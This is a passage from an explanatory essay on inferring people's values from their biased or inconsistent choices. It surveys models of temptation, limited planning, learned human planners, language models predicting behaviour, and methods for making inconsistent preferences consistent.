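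The two causes call for different help, and *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests telling them apart by asking whether people want to commit themselves in advance or keep their options open. A smoker who asks a friend never to lend him cigarettes expects to be tempted and wants to prevent it. Someone who is only unsure how she will feel next month has no reason to commit herself now, since she will know more by then. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that economists have accordingly treated a demand for commitment as evidence of sophisticated planning under temptation.

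A request for commitment is evidence of weak will, but this test misses naive planners, who do not ask for commitment because they do not expect to need it. Alice would refuse an offer to block her card at the doughnut shop because she expects to go to the café. To distinguish her from a patient person with vague forecasts, the observer would have to look for regret afterwards or ask her.

Another difficulty is that people may not have a fixed k. *Cognitive turn*, an essay on behavioural economics, reports that many supposedly stable biases vary strongly with the complexity of the choice and cues in the surroundings. If so, the k that fits Alice's choices about lunch may not fit her choices about her pension, and an observer who used the same k for both would partly mistake a change in circumstances for a change in values. Even with a fixed k, several reward functions can fit unlimited observations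 of behaviour, a problem that *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines.

### People who can only think so far ahead

Many bad choices involve no temptation. Suppose a hiker comes to a fork where one path has an immediate view, worth 3 to her, and the other is dull for four bends and then reaches a waterfall worth 8. If she looks only two bends ahead, she takes the path with the view. An observer who assumes she considered the whole route will infer that she prefers the view to the waterfall. If he knows how far ahead she looks, he will conclude only that she hasn't thought of the waterfall, and he can help by mentioning it.

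The simplest way to model limited planning is to give the planner a horizon. In the road-crossing study by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, the software trains several planners that share one reward function, with each adding up rewards over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10). Each uses a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its horizon. Another component then finds the mix of planners that best predicts the person's actions in each situation. On the simulated highway, the horizons ran from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Measures based on the inferred horizons correlated with how anxious and impulsive people had said they were in questionnaires, which suggests that the horizons reflect differences between people as well as improving the software's predictions.

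A fixed horizon cannot explain people who make a plan, follow it and then discover that it doesn't work. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan until she has examined a certain number of possibilities, carries out the best partial plan she has found, and then searches again. The number varies at random but is rarely very large.

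One test case is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. A simulated player who wants the blue gem uses her first key on the nearest door, gets closer to the gem, and then finds that she needed that key elsewhere and can no longer reach the gem. A perfect planner would never do this, and random slips explain it badly because every step she took was purposeful. But a planner with limited computation would do it, so the method still infers that she wants the blue gem.

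Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the player's goal at intervals during ten such runs, six of which involved detours or failures. Their judgements correlated with the method's at 0.89, and with a Boltzmann model's at 0.51. The difference was clearest when the player turned back. People quickly revised their estimates of her goal, but the Boltzmann model did not, because it treats undoing one's own steps as a fairly likely accident.

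On a larger set of simulated runs, the method identified the right gem 74 per cent of the time after a quarter of the run. A Boltzmann model that was given all the routes in advance was right 44 per cent of the time at that point, but three quarters of the way through it was more accurate than the method, with 80 per cent against 74. Modelling the search therefore mostly helps the observer understand sooner, which matters if he wants to help before the player wastes her key. It also takes less computing, because the observer extends a few plausible plans instead of solving the whole maze for every goal.

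The method assumes particular search habits, which real people might not share. In a trial with five people, it identified the right gem 79 per cent of the time and the right word in a block-stacking puzzle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. With simulated players who gave up their searches much sooner than the method assumed, its accuracy in the maze fell from 73 to 53 per cent. In every test the observer chose from a list of at most 20 possible goals, which is much easier than working out how someone weighs her career against her family.

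### Estimating how hard someone thinks

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's planning budget along with their goals. They point out that under the Boltzmann formula, the chance of a good choice depends on how much better it is than the alternatives, not on how hard it is to find. If a hiker takes the path to a waterfall when she can see the waterfall from the fork, but misses the path when a hill hides the waterfall, a limited planning budget can explain the difference where the formula cannot.

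Estimating budgets would be slow if the software had to start again for each one. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using search methods that can stop at any time and give their best answer so far. A search that examines 20 steps has already produced the answers for 1 to 19, so trying all the budgets takes no more computation than trying the largest.

Jacob and colleagues began with five simulated people in a maze, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the next moves, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model. This is a best case, because they generated the behaviour with the same search procedure that the method assumes.

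With real people, the improvement in prediction almost disappeared. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three, the two models were 84.0 and 83.9 per cent accurate when the researchers grouped players by skill. In chess, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, compared with 43.77 per cent for an established model that fits each group of players by adjusting how much it assumes they rely on instinct.

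The inferred budgets were more revealing than the predictions. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes thought about how the listener would interpret them. In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as they should if they measure thinking. So two models can predict equally well even if only one gives a sensible account of the person. But everyone in the chess data wanted to win, and the researchers built that goal into the model. The study is therefore good evidence that budgets measure effort, but little evidence about whether knowing the budget improves estimates of unknown values.

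Memory is another limited resource. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulate people who must look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. With a perfect memory, a person looks once and goes straight to the exit. If each memory has a 40 per cent chance of fading at every step, she spends longer looking, and at 70 per cent she goes back to check. If she forgets everything immediately, she skips the room and guesses. Each strategy is the best she can do with the memory she has. The software was given the simulated person's goal and, from up to 100 steps of behaviour, could estimate how forgetful she was, and so whether an assistant should give her a hint or tell her where to go.

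Some researchers make this into a general principle called resource rationality. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes it as treating decisions as the best use of limited mental resources. Dean's purchase in the wine shop is an example. He could have found a better bottle by reading every label, but the improvement would not have been worth the afternoon. Rawat and Rust mention similar work in economics, where each piece of information has a cost, so people choose to remain ignorant of some things.

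The principle makes the inference easier because the observer may assume only mistakes that save enough effort to make up for the worse choices they cause. Without this restriction, he could explain any choice by inventing a suitable mistake. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for tasks in which people with different limits would behave differently, so that the observer can measure those limits in advance. Resource rationality fits the hiker and the wine shop well, but it fits the smoker less well, because he has had years to think about smoking and is unlikely to need more time.

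### People who are still finding out what they like

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, drops the usual assumption that the way a person chooses stays fixed. A new subscriber to a film service may try westerns, comedies and documentaries before she discovers that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are weak evidence of her taste because she is still finding out what she likes.

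The paper considers two ways she might learn. The first assumes only that her average regret per film shrinks towards zero as she watches more. The observer can then find her favourite by predicting that she most wants whatever she chose last. If the best and worst films differ in value by 1, his total loss is at most 1 more than hers, so he learns to choose well for her about as fast as she does.

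But the observer may never find out anything else. If she always watches thrillers, she may value them at 1 and everything else at 0, or she may like every kind of film equally. She would behave the same way and have no regret in either case, so no method can tell the two apart on this assumption. If the service loses its thrillers, he won't know what to suggest.

The second kind of learner still makes random slips after she knows her own taste, in the way the Boltzmann formula describes. Her slips show what she likes second and third best, so the observer can work back from her choices to her values, as with the doughnuts and salad. If β is 1 and she has chosen 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, he would estimate that thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the counts, but their share of the record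 shrinks over time. The paper proves that the average error goes to zero if she learns fast enough, although rarely chosen films slow this.

So the observer can recover her full preferences only if her errors have the right pattern and he knows β. The paper acknowledges that Boltzmann choice is a poor description of bounded rationality, because choosing with those probabilities requires knowing exactly what each option is worth. It leaves more realistic learners to future work.

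### Whether the planning self should outrank the tempted self

Evans and colleagues take a person's true values to be her values before discounting. For Alice these are 6 for the doughnut and 10 for the café, so the café is what she really wants. They also say in their slides that the method, if it succeeds, can help people overcome their biases. Both claims assume that when Alice's preference at home differs from her preference at the shop door, the one at home is right.

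The mathematics doesn't require this, since the curve fits her behaviour equally well whether one calls the change at the door a lapse or a change of mind. One could say that she wants a doughnut when one is available, and that her plans at home were a poor forecast of this. The slides give the example of someone who wants at night to get up early but wants in the morning to sleep in. At night this person is not yet tired, so the plan is easy to make. If they have slept for only four hours, they may be a better judge in the morning of whether to get up.

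The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because even at home Alice does not act on her undiscounted values. If the café's value is 8 instead of 10, it is worth 1.33 to her at home, less than the doughnut's 1.5, and 2.67 at the shop door, where the doughnut is worth 6. She would choose the doughnut at every point on her walk, even though the café has the higher undiscounted value. She would prefer the café only if asked more than five minutes before she could reach the doughnut shop, when both meals are far enough away that the difference in delay no longer changes her ranking.

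That distant view has some merit because it doesn't favour whichever reward is closer, and many people think that saving two minutes is a bad reason to eat a worse lunch. But some discounting seems reasonable, since people may not live to enjoy a reward or may stop wanting it. An observer who removes all discounting will remove this reasonable part along with the weakness of will.

The discounting model also assumes that both selves want the same things and disagree only about time, so it treats the tempted self as a distorted version of the planner. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) instead models a person as two systems, which may differ in their utility functions, in how they discount the future, or in both. If the utility functions differ, the behaviour reflects two sets of values, and an observer who estimated both perfectly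 might still not know which to serve.

He needs some independent reason to call the doughnut a mistake. The forum post *What are biases anyway* argues that it is circular to define true values as those that remain once biases are gone if he also defines biases as departures from true values.

The person herself often provides a reason to favour one of her conflicting preferences over the other. Evans and colleagues use the example of a smoker who regrets smoking, and *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* observes that people with self-control problems tend to notice that their behaviour conflicts with their long-term goals. If someone plans to skip the doughnut, pays to avoid the shop and is sorry after eating one, her plan, her spending and her regret all suggest that she values skipping it more. People rarely do the reverse, such as arranging in advance not to regret a doughnut.

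This is a good reply, but it changes the basis of the argument. The case against the doughnut is now that she rejects it on reflection, and reflection does not always favour waiting. A man who has worked through every summer may wish he had taken more holidays, and may buy a non-refundable ticket so that he has to go. He is correcting for too much concern for the future, and a method that only removes discounting would not detect his problem. If a woman eats doughnuts, never tries to stop and never regrets it, the observer has no grounds for correcting her, even if her choices fit a hyperbolic curve.

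An assistant can limit the harm from a wrong judgement by letting Alice make the final decision. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which considers AI systems with a duty to act in a person's interests, suggests that such a system may be useful as an adviser that corrects inconsistent preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that help based on inferred goals can reduce people's autonomy, and say it should have their willing consent. If an assistant only tells Alice about the back street, she can ignore it when she wants a doughnut, but if it blocks her card at the shop, it needs to be right about which of her conflicting preferences to serve.

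## The view that the pattern of error can be learned from data

An observer can correct for temptation or short foresight only if someone has first described the error accurately. Psychologists have described many errors, but nobody can list them all. A third group of researchers would therefore learn from data how people turn their goals into actions. Data can reveal patterns that theorists miss. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, mention a neural network trained on about 13,000 choices between gambles, which captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

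### Training a network to plan as a person does

Shah and colleagues tested the idea by treating both the planner and the reward function as unknown. They represented the planner with a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and calculates how likely the person is to move in each direction. It starts from the rewards and updates the value of each square from the squares around it ten times, which spreads the value of a distant prize across the map. Training can change how the values spread, so the network can learn to plan badly in the way a particular person does.

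If the person's rewards are known, the software adjusts the network until the network's moves match hers. If the network is already trained, the software instead adjusts the rewards until the moves match.

When the observer has neither, it must assume something more, because behaviour alone does not determine the rewards, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. Even this assumption is not enough. A woman who always walks to the café may be good at reaching places she likes or good at reaching places she hates, and both explanations fit her behaviour on every map.

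They try two ways of ruling out the second account. One is to include some tasks in which the observer knows what the person wants. Suppose a woman can earn $10 by reaching a museum or $4 by stopping at a kiosk on the way, and she keeps stopping at the kiosk. The network learns this habit. If she later stops at a bakery in a town where nobody knows her tastes, the observer won't assume the bakery is her favourite place there.

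The other way is to assume that she plans nearly perfectly. The software first trains the network to copy simulated perfect planners. It then works out what rewards would explain her behaviour if she were one of them, and adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour better. Training changes both in small steps, so they tend to stay near this sensible starting point.

### Results with simulated people

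Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people. Six chose whichever move looked best to them: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who was too confident that their moves would work, and one who was not confident enough. The other six planned in the same ways but also made random mistakes.

They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. Methods that used known rewards were given the rewards for 7,000 of these and had to infer the rest. To score a method, the researchers let a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest possible true reward it earned.

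| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start near perfect planning, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Adjust planner and rewards together without that start | 2.6% |

All five methods used the same kind of network, so the differences in their results come from their assumptions. Learning helped most with people who were both biased and prone to slips. For the naive discounter with slips, learning from known rewards achieved 98.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 for assuming Boltzmann choice and 52.8 for assuming perfection. For people who made no slips, assuming perfection often did about as well as learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because someone who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where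 it is, even if she takes an odd route.

A network also plans less accurately than an exact calculation. When the person really was a perfect planner, exact planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, against 86.9 for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results support learning more than that conclusion suggests. Exact planning recovered only 8.7 per cent when the person planned perfectly but made random slips, and it averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve people. It does better than the learned planner when its assumptions are nearly right, but real people make slips.

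### Good predictions from the wrong values

The researchers also rearranged the walls, left the rewards alone, and checked how well each method predicted a person's moves. When the person was a perfect planner, the method that adjusted everything together without a sensible start predicted best. It predicted 72.4 per cent of her moves but recovered only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. Only one variant recovered less, and it also lacked a sensible start. The exact planner predicted worst, at 25.7 per cent, but recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward. Its low score is partly harmless, because several moves are often equally good and the method can't predict which one she will take.

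The high score is more worrying because, if the software can adjust both the network and the rewards, the reward numbers can be any code that the network has learned to turn into the right moves, whether or not they measure what the person values. For example, every prize could have a negative number, as long as the network produces moves towards negative numbers.

Moving the walls does not expose this mistake, because the errors in the planner and the rewards still cancel out. They stop cancelling out when an assistant keeps the inferred rewards but replaces the person's planner with a better one, which is the purpose of inferring rewards. A planner that seeks positive rewards would then avoid everything she wants.

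### Learning what people overlook

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a particular bias. Researchers could specify the general form of the error and estimate the details from data. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) does this for yes-or-no decisions in which the person may not have noticed all the evidence.

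They begin with people who use all the evidence, and show that hard decisions reveal more about values than easy ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who is certainly healthy, so that decision doesn't reveal how someone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different values will decide differently.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that he is having one, c the cost of treating him needlessly, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat a real heart attack. Then:

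expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

expected cost of not treating = q × (1 − c)

Treating is the better choice whenever q is greater than c, so the probability at which the doctor starts treating reveals her values. If she starts at 20 per cent, c is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. If every patient were certain to be having a heart attack or certain not to be, she would make the same decisions whatever the value of c.

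Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions an observer needs to see. He can misjudge c by more than 0.05 only if he has seen no patient whose probability is within 0.05 above her threshold, or none within 0.05 below it. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, seeing 74 decisions reduces the chance of such an error to less than 5 per cent. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, he needs to see 738.

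Now suppose that the doctor is rushed and checks only blood pressure and heart rate. One patient's chance of a heart attack is 90 per cent based on his full record but only 10 per cent based on those two readings, and she sends him home. An observer who thinks she read the full record will infer that c is above 0.9, which would mean she considers a needless treatment at least nine times as bad as a missed heart attack. If the observer knows what she checked, the decision shows only that c is above 0.1.

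If the observer knows what the decision-maker overlooks, he needs to see no more of her decisions than before. If he doesn't know, he can still work out both her habit and her values under certain technical conditions, because her decisions will vary with blood pressure but not with the results she ignores. He needs more data in that case, since halving his error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

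The proofs assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor makes the best use of whatever she checks. If the observer assumed only that the doctor's decisions were close to the best possible, even unlimited data would not determine c.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* applies a similar approach to driving. It models a driver who plans with a picture of the road that leaves some objects out. She favours pictures that contain few objects and still lead to good plans, but her habits of attention also affect which objects she includes. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice. The software estimates the strength of these habits from the routes she takes.

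In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, the software estimated the habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than the habit of ignoring parked cars. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so even drivers who tended to ignore parked cars had a strong reason to notice them. Ordinary driving may therefore reveal least about the most dangerous habits. The software was also given the drivers' values, so the test shows that it can learn errors when the values are known, but not that it can learn both together.

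### Models trained on millions of human choices

Researchers now have far more data on real people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a large language model on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

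In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than specialised psychological models did. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also beat a specialised model when the story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and again when participants had a third option to choose from.

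Centaur also helped the researchers find a pattern that nobody had described. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers had a rule that fitted fairly well, in which people pick the product with more good ratings and let the best expert break ties. In all the choices they examined that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability predicted choices about as well as Centaur did, and a reader can understand it. This is good evidence that data can help complete the list of human errors and shortcuts.

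It is less clear how far such models can be trusted in new situations. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion, but on eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best model not trained on human choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports similar trouble with a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data. When Centaur did the task itself, it stuck with outdated rules much more than people do.

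These models use the details of the task, although some critics suspected that they only continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet hid what participants saw and what feedback they got, but left their choices visible, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned from training. Even so, Oh and Gobet say that the models explain nothing about how people arrive at a choice. The models are useful for showing how predictable people are, and so how much a good theory still has to explain.

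### Whether language models expect people to be too rational

Many AI assistants learn about human choices only from their general training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five language models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical problem might offer $50 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but many people prefer the certain $50.

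When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it almost always predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payoff. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. The model's predictions were closer to human behaviour when researchers asked it what monkeys would choose.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Taking one sweet instead of a bag of two others shows a stronger liking for it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The models ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, because people, like the models, tend to assume that others choose rationally.

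This result is a further reason to doubt human judgement as the standard against which Evans and colleagues tested their method, although their judges did at least recognise temptation.

Newer language models are not clearly better at predicting people, and this may be partly because of the training that turns them into assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) compared models before and after this training, using experiments with 208,021 people. The assistants were worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The difference was small, but in one family of models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.16 over four generations. Developers train assistants to give correct answers, which may overwrite what the models had learned about human mistakes. Further training on human choices, as with Centaur, instead improved predictions.

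A model can also make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked twelve models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when it was a treat. According to the theory the researchers used, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. By varying prices and quality, the researchers could measure these two changes in ten of the models, and they found both in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt. Someone who used such a model to stand in for a shopper could correctly predict that she will buy the expensive jam and still be wrong about how much the quality is worth to her.

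### Whether better prediction gives better knowledge of values

Centaur predicts what people will do without separating what they want from how they plan. That is enough in an experiment where the instructions set the goal, but no one assigns people a goal when they shop or read the news.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. He loves crisps and can't stop once he has opened a bag, so he has always bought small bags. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts very well what he will eat, but as with the smoker, these predictions do not show what he values, and he ends up eating far more crisps than he wants to.

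They also describe an audit of Facebook's news feed, which ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. The audit found that the feed ranked posts by friends of a different race or religion lower, although users said they valued these posts as much as those by other friends. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show this bias, probably because people think more carefully about whom to befriend than about which post to click. A system that treated both kinds of behaviour as equally good evidence would learn the bias as a preference.

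The comparison suggests that an observer needs different kinds of data, not just more of the same. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions, then checking whether they change their choices. People who have already thought a decision through should change less. The pantry could ask its owner whether he wants large bags or small ones before it places the order. If he asks for small bags, his answer provides information that no record of his eating could. But the wording of the question could influence his answer, so a change of mind doesn't prove that his earlier choice was a mistake.

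## The view that only self-consistent value systems should count

A fourth group of researchers looks for signs of error in the record of choices, instead of starting from a theory of error or from cases where the person's values are already known. If a woman chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, and nothing about her or the drinks has changed, an observer can see that she contradicted herself without knowing why.

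A self-consistency filter is a rule that discards or gives less weight to whatever contradicts itself. It can filter one person's choices, keeping those that fit together, or look for a consistent version of a whole value system, meaning a set of wants and principles. It can also give people with muddled wishes less say in a joint decision. Such a rule needs no judge who knows the right answer, unlike the method of Horter and colleagues, which relied on a language model to spot biased ratings. Researchers dispute whether consistent values are more likely to be right.

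### Dropping as few choices as possible

Economists needed these tools because real people almost never pass an exact test of consistency. A single slip makes a whole record of choices fail, as Dean points out in the lecture notes *Testing for Rationality* (2015). Economists have therefore tried to measure how far a record is from being consistent, and several of their measures also show which choices to keep.

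Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to look for the largest set of a person's choices that contains no cycle. The person's score is the size of that set, and a filter drops the other choices. In one of Dean's examples, two people make five choices each. The first person's choices become consistent when one is removed and the second person's when two are removed, so they score 4 and 3.

Suppose an observer has seen a woman choose between pairs of lunches 20 times. She took A over B 9 times, B over C 8 times, and C over A 3 times. Her choices form a cycle, but some rankings fit more of them than others:

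| Ranking, best first | Choices that fit | Choices dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 + 8 = 17 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 3 + 9 = 12 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 8 + 3 = 11 | 9 |

The other three rankings fit 9 choices at most. The filter therefore drops her preference for C over A, which the fewest choices support, and gives her ranking of the lunches as A, B, C. It puts A above C, even though she took C every time she had to choose between them, because more of her choices support A over B and B over C.

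The result also depends on how often the observer happened to see each pair. If he had watched her choose between A and C 20 times instead of 3, and she had taken C every time, the weakest link would have been B over C, and the ranking would have been C, A, B.

If the observer saw each choice equally often, say 5 times, then the ranking A, B, C fits 10 of the 15 choices, and so do B, C, A and C, A, B. No two lunches keep the same order in all three rankings, so the observer has to add another rule or admit that he cannot tell from the record which lunch she prefers.

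Finding the largest consistent set can also take a very long time when the record is big. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the right size, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (the open question of whether P equals NP).

Dean describes an alternative that keeps all the choices and explains them with as few consistent rankings as possible. Someone may prefer a bicycle to an umbrella on dry days and the umbrella on wet ones. An observer who can't see the weather will find these choices contradictory, but two rankings explain them all. The number of rankings can differ between people with the same Houtman-Maks score. In Dean's example, two people each make four choices, of which at most two are consistent with each other, but one person's choices require two rankings and the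 other's require three.

### Weighing contradictions by their cost

Counting contradictions gives one over pennies the same weight as one over a month's wages. The economist Sydney Afriat suggested measuring them in money instead, and his efficiency index is now the most common one in applied work, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024).

Dean's notes contain an example that shows how it works. Carla and Dora (the names are invented) each have $10 to spend on two days. On the first day apples and buns cost $2 each, and on the second day apples cost $3 and buns $1. Carla first buys 1 apple and 4 buns, and Dora buys 2 apples and 3 buns. On the second day both buy 3 apples and 1 bun. Both contradict themselves, because on each day they could have bought the other day's basket for less than they spent:

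| | Cost of the other basket on day 1 | Cost of the other basket on day 2 | Afriat's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | $8 | $7 | 0.8 |
| Dora | $8 | $9 | 0.9 |

Under Afriat's method, a choice reveals a preference only if the rejected basket cost less than a fraction e of what the person spent. The observer lowers e from 1 until the contradictions disappear, and the value of e at that point is the index.

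For Carla this happens at 0.8. Her first choice no longer counts, because the other basket cost $8 and 0.8 of her spending is also $8. Her second choice still counts, so under the filter she counts as preferring the apples she bought on day 2. For Dora it happens at 0.9, where her second choice no longer counts, so the result is a preference for her basket from day 1. The Houtman-Maks method could not have determined either person's preference, because dropping either day's choice would make the record consistent.

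Economists often interpret the gap between the critical cost efficiency index and 1 as the share of their money that a person wasted. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions this interpretation and shows that a person can score as more rational than someone whose preferences are more stable. Dean adds that one wildly inconsistent choice can bring the index down to zero, while further contradictions, however many, leave it unchanged unless one is worse than the worst so far.

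One can also combine counting and cost by putting a price on each comparison and removing the set with the lowest total price that breaks every cycle. Suppose someone chooses X although Y was $1 cheaper, Y although Z was $1 cheaper, and Z although X was $10 cheaper. Removing either $1 comparison breaks the cycle and keeps Z above X, but removing the first puts Y above both, while removing the second puts Y below both.

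These ties are one reason to doubt that a best-fitting set of values exists. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) reports that minimising the standard measures of inconsistency usually does not yield a best-fitting utility function. It also reports that an observer can still extract some robust comparisons and use them to judge what would make the person better off.

### Keeping only the comparisons that nothing contradicts

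Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base their whole method on such robust comparisons. They take guidance from choices wherever these agree, without looking for values hidden behind them, and accept that there may be no answer where choices conflict.

The method starts from a full description of what a person would choose from every set of options in every kind of situation. The observer first separates the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation, such as the order of the menu, the default option and the time at which she decides, that may affect her choice but should not affect anyone's view of what is good for her. To classify a feature, he can ask whether it would change if someone else chose for her. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option, whereas "chosen by her, at the last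 minute" describes the chooser and is therefore an ancillary condition.

He may then set aside situations that confuse or manipulate her. Using the rest, he ranks x above y if and only if she never takes y when x is available.

Suppose a woman will pay up to $30 for a bottle of wine if she has just seen a high number, and up to $20 if she has just seen a low one. At $15 she buys it in both cases, so buying is better for her. At $35 she never buys it, so keeping her money is better. At $25 her choice depends on the number, so the method doesn't determine which option is better. If the numbers affected her less, this would happen over a smaller range of prices, and if they had no effect, the method would give the same results as ordinary revealed preference.

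It also does not settle Alice's choice between the café and the doughnut. To settle it, an observer has to set aside either her choice at home or her choice at the shop door, and Bernheim and Rangel say that he cannot tell which one to set aside from her pattern of choices.

The preferences that remain after this filter never form a cycle. If they ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the woman couldn't choose any of them when offered all three, because she never takes B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. But she has to take something, so the cycle is impossible.

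The argument needs her choice from all three options, which the record of 20 lunches lacks. If the observer knows only her choices from pairs, Bernheim and Rangel's rule reproduces her cycle. If he learns, or can predict, that she takes A when all three are on offer, the rule keeps A above B and B above C. It leaves A and C unranked, because she takes C from the pair and A from the three. Unlike the Houtman-Maks filter, the rule does not use the other links to put A above C.

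The rule is this cautious because it never ranks anything else in a set above the option she chose from it in an admissible situation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rules with this property, theirs ranks the most options. They give the example of a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is on offer, but takes nothing when she faces thirty flavours. The rule allows one to say either that she is best off with nothing, because that is what she chose, or that she is best off with strawberry, because she chose it when the decision was manageable.

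The drawback is that a single contradictory choice removes a comparison, however many other choices support it. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if the observer counted choices from every conceivable situation, conflicts between them might make choice almost useless as a guide. The results therefore depend heavily on which situations the observer excludes.

### Finding the nearest consistent preferences

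Other proposals start with a whole system of preferences, cycles included, and look for the consistent system that differs from it least. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the pseudonymous writer niplav represents the original preferences as dots joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means the person prefers A to B. A program goes through every possible ranking, draws all the arrows that the ranking implies, and counts how many arrows it would have to add to the original or delete from it to match. It returns the ranking that needs the fewest changes, or several rankings if they tie.

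For the three lunches they do tie. The arrows record only the direction of each preference, so the counts of 9, 8 and 3 disappear, and each of the three rankings in the first table needs two changes. Ties are common. Across all possible sets of arrows between four options, niplav found an average of about 3.4 equally near rankings, and the average rose with the number of options. The search also slows down quickly as options are added, since seven options have 5,040 rankings. In a summary of later work, niplav (2023) uses seven criteria to compare two ways of making preferences consistent, and reports that two of the criteria are incompatible.

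In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, Aird and Shovelain (2020) propose representing a person's preferences as a vector field, a tool from physics. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map does with wind. Here, each point is a possible state of the world, and its arrow shows which way the person would like to move from there and how strongly.

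Their example is a buyer who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The method takes these preferences as its input, together with the features that matter to her, here the weight and sportiness of each car. It would then run in four steps:

1. Place the cars on a map with weight along one side and sportiness along the other.
2. Draw arrows between the cars and extend the pattern to the rest of the map, much as one fits a line to scattered data.
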